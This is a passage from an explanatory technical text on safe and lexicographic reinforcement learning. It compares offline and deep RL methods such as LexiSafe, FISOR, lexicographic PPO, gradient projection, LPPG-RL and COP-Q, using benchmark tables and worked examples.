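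Yang and colleagues compared the single-cost version of LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 tasks. BC-Safe imitates recorded runs that stayed within the limit. COptiDICE adjusts how often the policy visits each state and action, and CPQ penalises actions that are missing from the data. FISOR looks for states from which the agent can avoid all future violations. LSPC-O, from the paper just mentioned, trains separate models for safety and performance. The averages below come from the scores for individual tasks.

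| Method | Safe tasks out of 12 | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Safety Gymnasium: cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Bullet Safety Gym: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.51 | 2.62 | 0.53 | 2.32 |
| CPQ | 7 | −0.08 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

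LexiSafe earned the most reward on average and met the cost limit on every task. But it had more than four times the cost of LSPC-O in Safety Gymnasium for only 0.02 more reward, and about twice the cost in Bullet Safety Gym for 0.07 more. Yang and colleagues disregard differences between costs below 1, which makes sense if only staying within the limit matters. A user who wanted as few violations as possible would prefer FISOR or LSPC-O. According to *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), FISOR minimises cost directly instead of aiming for a given limit, which is closer to a strict order.

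Tighter limits are harder to meet. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used limits of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. LSPC exceeded them on 11 of 26 tasks, and only FISOR and the paper's own method, FOCAL, stayed within them on all 26. The paper did not test LexiSafe.

They did, however, study the weighted copying that LexiSafe uses. Because the advantage is in an exponent, a small error in estimating it can greatly change an action's weight. With β = 1, overestimating an advantage by 3 makes the weight about 20 times too large. FOCAL instead adjusts its actions in the direction the value networks indicate, while staying close to the recorded ones. When Keswani and colleagues put weighted copying into FOCAL, its cost fluctuated more on both tasks they examined and sometimes exceeded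 the limit during training.

### Who certifies the safe set?

The designer of a safe-support agent has to know before training starts which states are safe. On FrozenLake, that means knowing where the holes are. If the designer of the loading-platform robot can mark the ledge on a map, the behaviour policy can avoid it, and the robot doesn't need to learn about it by trial and error.

A record of past safety is weaker evidence. If a controller has completed 1,000 independent runs without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million runs without an accident. The record also applies only to the conditions of those runs, and a behaviour policy changes those conditions by adding the randomness it needs to explore. Liu and colleagues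 list certifying the safety of learned policies as an open problem in offline learning.

### Outside the data

A state can be safe now and still make an accident unavoidable. For example, a robot may be moving towards a wall too fast to stop. If an operator always halts the robot just before it hits the wall, the recording contains the approach but no collision, and an offline agent may learn that approaching the wall is harmless.

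Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They removed all unsafe samples from the recordings for 17 tasks but kept many of the moments leading up to them. FISOR and plain imitation then met the cost limit on none of the tasks, CAPS (another offline method) on one and LSPC on two. Recordings of a careful controller would be easier to learn from, because it would have kept its distance from danger. But the results show that removing accidents from the data can make the resulting policy less safe.

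Their remedy, PROCO, adds knowledge from outside the recorded data. A language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function that also marks states near the danger as unsafe. The researchers check this function against up to 100 unsafe samples. A learned model of the environment then simulates what could happen after each recorded state, so the agent can enter unsafe states in simulation. With PROCO, FISOR met the limit on 15 tasks, CAPS on 12 and LSPC on 8. Average reward fell, for example from 0.50 to 0.14 for FISOR.

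An agent can still misjudge cost when its recordings include accidents. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CPQ's cost was more than nine times the limit on two tasks where a car had to press buttons, yet CPQ earned almost no reward on the driving tasks. They explain that small errors in reward values rarely matter much, but an error in cost can put a policy over the limit.

### The price of not exploring

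An agent that stays close to known behaviour can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the loading-platform robot learns only from runs that went two tiles inland, which take nine moves. A route one tile inland would take seven moves and be just as safe, but the robot has no data about it. The robot therefore earns about 0.430 (0.9⁸) instead of 0.531 (0.9⁶). An offline agent can still do better than any single recorded run by combining good parts of several, but only if the recorded runs include all of those parts.

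*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from drone-network control in which 97 per cent of the data come from a cautious policy with an average reward of 16. Imitating the data also earns about 16, and an offline algorithm that penalises unfamiliar actions earns only about 17. The textbook suggests starting with offline learning and then continuing online under close monitoring, but cautions that this is "not a loophole around safety", because the agent must meet online safety requirements as soon as it starts collecting new data.

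One way to continue is to explore only slightly beyond what the agent already knows. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) proposes training a fixed policy offline to do its main task while gathering data near the edge of what it knows. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Coros and Krause let an agent try promising new behaviour and hand control back to a conservative policy when necessary. When the agent plans in its learned model, a simulated run ends as soon as the conservative policy takes over, so the agent has a reason to look for behaviour that doesn't trigger this takeover. On the loading platform, a robot using this method could discover the seven-move route, provided the conservative policy could still bring it back safely from one tile inland.

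## How well does the ordering work with neural networks?

A table can't handle camera images or joint angles that vary continuously. A neural network can estimate values for states the agent has never visited, but its estimates always contain some error. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error usually does little harm because the agent still picks an action nearly as good as the best one, but in a lexicographic order, a small error in risk can remove the best action from the shortlist.

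### Noisy estimates and broken ties

Suppose the safest action in some state has a true risk of 0.02, and another action has the same risk but brings more reward. A network estimates both risks with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent wrongly drops the more rewarding action whenever its estimated risk exceeds the other by more than the tolerance. A wider tolerance makes this mistake rarer, but it also lets in worse actions, such as one with a true risk of 0.04:

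| Tolerance | Chance of dropping the tied action | Chance of keeping an action with twice the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.01 | 24 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 0.03 | 2 per cent | 76 per cent |

With a table, more experience would shrink the errors in the risk estimates, and the agent could use a small tolerance when comparing them. A network's errors may never disappear, because all states share the same weights and correcting one estimate changes others. The tolerance then has to be larger than the typical error. But the convergence theorem for the tabular algorithm requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between two unequal risks, and a network may not be accurate enough for any tolerance to meet both conditions.

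*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) studies noisy estimates using thresholded lexicographic ordering, partly because earlier work had found this ordering particularly sensitive to them. The study used tables, but it predicts that neural networks will make the problem worse. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the agent changes its preferred action more often when two actions have similar values, because it needs more updates to tell which is better. Each change also disturbs the values of earlier states, which depend on what the agent does next.

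Errors also make the agent underestimate risk. The risk update takes the minimum over next actions, which tends to select an estimate that is too low. If four actions each have a true risk of 0.02 and the errors are as before, the lowest estimate is about 0.01 on average. Skalse and colleagues reduce this bias in a version of their algorithm that keeps two tables for each criterion, one to choose the next action and the other to estimate its value. They proved that this version converges under the same conditions as the original.

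*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a further problem with a fixed threshold, for an agent that learns to avoid collisions. In the older method of Gábor and colleagues, the agent caps its values at the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.1 it records every risk below 0.1 as exactly 0.1. Suppose the next state is safe, but the network estimates its capped risk as 0.102 instead of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update gives 0.99 · 0.102 = 0.101, and a safe action fails the test because its value is above the threshold. This happens once the network overestimates the capped risk by more than about 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin would be 0.011.

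Li and Czarnecki called learned Q-values "empirically very inaccurate" and replaced the threshold with a tolerance measured from the best action's value. This helps if the network overestimates every action in a state by a similar amount, because the differences between actions stay roughly right. In simulation, their agent learned to drive on multilane roads and through intersections, and could then drive on a ring road without further training. When it explored a lower-ranked objective, such as obeying traffic rules, it chose at random only among the actions that higher-ranked objectives allowed.

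### The experiments of 2022

Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic algorithms in simulation. Lexicographic deep Q-learning, or LDQN, filters actions as the tabular algorithm does but estimates their values with neural networks. Lexicographic A2C and lexicographic PPO train a policy network directly. For all three, the first objective was to minimise cost and the second was to maximise reward.

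The researchers compared the lexicographic algorithms with three algorithms that need explicit targets. RCPO maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and cost fall within chosen ranges. VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given amount. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times in each of three environments.

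In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. RCPO had a cost limit of 10, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost under 10 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly as much as ordinary deep Q-learning, which ignores cost. Lexicographic A2C and PPO reduced the cost further but earned less reward.

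This was LDQN's best result, but it still didn't achieve a strict order. Plots of the learned policies show that the cart sometimes left the safe region, although Skalse and colleagues note that an agent can earn a high reward without leaving it. They also varied LDQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 in this environment and found that performance changed only gradually. That is reassuring, but a tolerance of 1 is small compared with the other algorithms' cost limit of 10.

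GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. On each step, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.1. LDQN was the safest algorithm and earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the starting square. Lexicographic A2C and PPO were somewhat less safe than LDQN and about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC, but they usually reached the goal and earned the most reward. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

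LDQN performed best in GridNav when judged by a strict order. Every step towards the goal risked a slip onto an unsafe square, and staying near the start avoided most of that danger. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the goal would have needed a larger tolerance. LDQN's tolerance was 5 per cent of the best value, which is tiny when the safest action has almost no expected cost. The networks had no hidden layers, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

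### Did the algorithms fail gracefully?

In the third environment, Intersection, a car has to cross a junction in dense traffic. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about the same cost as an agent that acted at random, but learned to earn more reward. Lexicographic A2C and RCPO earned the most reward of the algorithms that took cost into account.

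Skalse and colleagues write that when the first objective is too difficult, their algorithms "fail gracefully by optimising the second objective". This is a fair description if the second objective is worth having by itself. For example, a delivery robot that can't learn to ride smoothly can still benefit from learning to be quick.

Calling this failure graceful is misleading when the first objective is avoiding collisions. The designer put safety first, but the car was better at reaching its destination and no better than chance at avoiding crashes. Someone who watched only the reward during training would have seen steady progress. To fail gracefully, the car would have to stop before the junction or alert its operator, but nothing in the algorithm triggers either response.

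The lexicographic order also doesn't explain the rise in reward, since RCPO, which has no such order, did about as well as lexicographic A2C. The experiment doesn't show how much safer the car could have been, because Skalse and colleagues don't report the lowest achievable cost. If other vehicles would hit the car whatever it did, pursuing reward would be the right response. They gave RCPO a cost limit of 1, which a car that crashed exactly once in every run would have met.

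### Sampling actions instead of listing them

Like the tabular algorithm, LDQN can't handle continuous actions, and dividing them into a fixed set of values soon becomes impractical. A robot arm with nine controls and only five settings for each has nearly two million possible actions.

Rietz and colleagues avoid the list by sampling. Their method, prioritized soft Q-decomposition, builds on soft Q-learning, in which the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q). It learns the most important task first, then combines it with the next task through

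Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a),

where c is 1 if the action is within the tolerance on the first task and 0 if it isn't, and Q₂ is the value for the second task. Since ln 1 = 0, a permitted action keeps its value. An excluded action gets minus infinity and is never chosen. If two permitted actions have values of 1 and 2 and an excluded one has a value of 5, the agent picks them 27, 73 and 0 per cent of the time.

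The agent finds permitted actions by sampling from the policy it learned for the first task, which already favours them. It discards any sample outside the tolerance and uses Q₂ to choose among the rest.

Rietz and colleagues first tried combining two tasks without further training. A simulated agent had to reach a goal at the top of a map while avoiding an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. It never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U. It had learned Q₂ separately, as though it could drive straight through the obstacle, so a position inside the U looked close to the goal. The agent fixed this by relearning Q₂ with the restriction in place, using only data recorded during its earlier training. Its paths became about as good as those of a conventional path planner.

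The researchers also trained the agent and several other methods on the second task, after all of them had learned to avoid the obstacle. Only prioritized soft Q-decomposition had no collisions during this training, though some of the others earned more reward by cutting through the obstacle. This is a form of safety during learning, but only for the second task, because the agent had to learn about the obstacle beforehand. A robot that learned this by trial and error would have collided with the obstacle then.

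In a larger test, Rietz and colleagues simulated a Franka Emika Panda robot arm with nine continuous controls. The arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden volume. The combined policy stayed out of the volume even before it was retrained, whereas a policy based on the plain sum of the two values went through it. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the tolerance is hard when networks estimate the values, and suggest checking in a few important states whether the tolerance excludes the actions it should.

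### Lexicographic PPO

Another approach is to directly adjust the parameters of a policy network, usually thousands or more, that determine how it acts. For each objective, training estimates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

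Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic version first improves safety and records the level it reaches, k. It then improves reward, subject to safety staying above k − τ, where τ is a tolerance. An adjustable penalty weight λ, similar to the one Yang and colleagues use in LexiSafe, enforces this condition. For example, if the lowest risk reached is 0.02 and τ is 0.005, λ grows while the risk is above 0.025, and later updates put more weight on safety. Once the risk falls below 0.025, λ shrinks again.

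In practice, the algorithm trains both objectives at once, but it updates the policy for reward more slowly so that safety can converge first. Skalse and colleagues prove that this reaches a lexicographic optimum if ordinary PPO would reach an optimum for a single objective. The proof requires strong conditions, and the remaining error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. During training, λ responds only after safety has fallen too far, so the policy can temporarily be too risky.

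### Removing the part that harms safety

Tercan and Prabhu instead change the direction of each update. If the reward gradient would reduce safety, they remove the part that conflicts with it. This is called a projection, and its simplest form is

d = g_r − (g_r · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s,

where g_r is the reward gradient, g_s the safety gradient and d the direction the update takes. The dot in g_r · g_s means multiplying matching components and adding the results.

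Take a policy with just two parameters, a safety gradient of (1, 1) and a reward gradient of (1, −3). Their product is 1 · 1 + (−3) · 1 = −2. It is negative, so following the reward gradient would reduce safety. The squared length of the safety gradient is 2, which gives

d = (1, −3) − (−2/2) · (1, 1) = (2, −2).

The dot product of (2, −2) with the safety gradient is 0, and with the reward gradient it is 8. With a step size of 0.01, the update raises reward by about 0.08 and leaves safety roughly unchanged. The original gradient would have raised reward by about 0.10 and lowered safety by about 0.02.

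The update can still change safety slightly, because a gradient is exact only for infinitely small steps. Suppose safety is −(x² + y²)/2 and the parameters x and y are both −1, which gives the safety gradient of (1, 1) used above. The update moves them to −0.98 and −1.02, and safety falls from −1 to −1.0004. The decrease is small, but it recurs with every such update.

Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction slightly towards the safety gradient. In one test they used a tilt of 2 degrees. In the example, that tilt would raise safety by about 0.0014 if the step stayed the same length, which more than offsets the loss of 0.0004. They prove that such updates never reduce a more important objective if the steps are small enough and every objective is smooth and concave, meaning shaped like a single hill. The objectives of a neural network policy generally don't have this shape.

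Researchers combined the method with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates the policy after each complete episode, and tested it on mazes where thresholded Q-learning fails. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. When reaching the goal came first, as in the maze where the thresholded agent kept driving into a wall, 4 of 10 runs reached that level.

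In another test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree, where each fruit has six nutrients ranked by importance. Thresholded Q-learning and projection without a tilt both failed to find it. Projection with the right tilt succeeded, although Tercan and Prabhu averaged these results over only three runs.

### Several priorities at once

*LPPG-RL*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, extends projection to longer lists of objectives. At each update, it looks for a direction that does not reduce any of the more important objectives, at least for very small steps, and is as close as possible to the gradient of the least important one.

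The researchers use Dykstra's algorithm, which projects on each objective's gradient in turn and repeats the cycle, because correcting for the second objective can undo the correction for the first. Before projecting on an objective again, the algorithm adds back what the last projection on it removed, which leads to the closest permitted direction. With three objectives, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per update, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With 100 objectives, it was no longer faster.

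Projection alone can also fail to improve safety, however poor it is. In the two-parameter example, the update improves only reward. The convergence theorem in *LPPG-RL* doesn't rule this out, because the largest step size it allows is proportional to the dot product of the update and each gradient. For safety, that product is 0 here, so the theorem covers only a step size of zero.

The method uses subproblem exploration. Before each update, it draws a random number N and considers only the N most important objectives. With three objectives, about a third of the updates therefore improve the first one and ignore the other two.

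The main experiments use a simulated map, where an agent has to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. The researchers trained each method for a million steps in each of ten runs. The best possible scores are 100 for the boundary and 0 for the obstacle:

| Method | Boundary | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
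| Lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle. The others scored higher on the goal because they went through the obstacle. When the researchers added a lower-priority goal, the full method scored 587 on the more important goal and 459 on the less important one, while the version without subproblem exploration scored 199 and 604.

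Under a strict ordering, though, LPPG-RL ranks last in the first table. Staying within the boundary is the top priority, and LPPG-RL scores 98 on it against 100, so the obstacle should not affect the ranking. The researchers attribute the missing two points to random exploration and count the objective as achieved. That is reasonable, but it amounts to applying a tolerance after the experiment.

The same thing happened in a harder simulation, in which a humanoid robot had to stay upright, move forward and save energy. The comparison was with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum of the three, over five runs each:

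| Method | Staying upright | Moving forward | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 571 ± 53 | 62 ± 22 | 27 ± 3 |
| LPPG-RL | 543 ± 30 | 108 ± 32 | 16 ± 1 |

LPPG-RL did better on both of the less important objectives and slightly worse on the most important one, although that last difference is within the variation between runs. The researchers think subproblem exploration makes too few updates for staying upright. At the default reward of 5 points per step, the robots stayed up for an average of about 109 steps with LPPG-RL and 114 with PPO, and neither method reliably kept them from falling.

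### Putting safety first in the uncertainty

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) puts safety first when the agent estimates values, whereas the methods described so far do so when the agent chooses an action or updates its policy. It trains three networks that each predict a reward value and a safety value, where a higher safety value is better, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

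A cautious agent could simply lower both estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. But the errors are often related. If networks that predict high safety tend to predict low reward, it is unlikely that both true values are low, and assuming so makes the agent too pessimistic to learn efficiently. COP-Q lowers the safety estimate according to its own uncertainty, then uses the correlation between the two to decide how much to lower the reward estimate. (The name refers to Cholesky factorisation, the matrix calculation that makes this possible.)

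When safety and reward have equal weight, the reductions are

safety: β · σ_s / √2

reward: β · σ_r · (ρ + √(1 − ρ²)) / √2,

where σ_s and σ_r are the standard deviations of the networks' predictions, ρ is their correlation and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose both standard deviations are 10 and β is 1. With no correlation, both estimates fall by 7.1. With a correlation of −0.6, the safety estimate still falls by 7.1, but the reward estimate falls by only 1.4.

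With neural networks, the agent doesn't rank actions lexicographically. In tasks where a failure ends the episode, it maximises the sum of the adjusted reward and safety values, so enough reward can outweigh a loss of safety. In the other tasks, it keeps an expected cost under a limit.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots, with ten training runs for each. They counted how often the final policies fell in 1,000 test episodes:

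| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate for each value | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Separate networks for each value | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower estimate for the sum | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The humanoid fell in about 3 per cent of episodes with COP-Q and in more than 90 per cent with every other method. The humanoid's safety and reward estimates had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.41, and the method should help most when this correlation is strongly negative. On the four-legged ant, the correlation was close to zero and COP-Q made no real difference.

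However, the "safety" value in this test included forward speed as well as staying upright, and the "reward" value covered only saving energy. The test therefore shows that the robots learned to walk without falling, but not that they would give up speed to avoid a fall.

Li and colleagues also tested tasks with a cost limit. In the hardest task, a simulated robot had to reach goals among fixed and moving hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. COP-Q's cost settled below or close to the limit. Two more cautious methods, SACLag-UCB and CAL, had almost no cost but earned much less reward. Whether COP-Q did better depends on the designer's aim, since an agent that put safety strictly first would prefer the policies with almost no cost.

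All these tests ran in simulators, as did those in *LPPG-RL* and those by Skalse, Rietz, Tercan and their colleagues.

In a final experiment, Li and colleagues moved forward speed from the safety value to the reward value, leaving a safety signal of 1 for every step the robot stayed upright and 0 when it fell. COP-Q was no safer than using separate networks, and learning became particularly unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. With such a simple signal, the networks' safety predictions hardly differ, so small errors in measuring their disagreement can greatly change the correction. This is a serious limitation for learning risk as a probability, because the error signal that Geibel and Wysotzki use also changes only when the agent fails.
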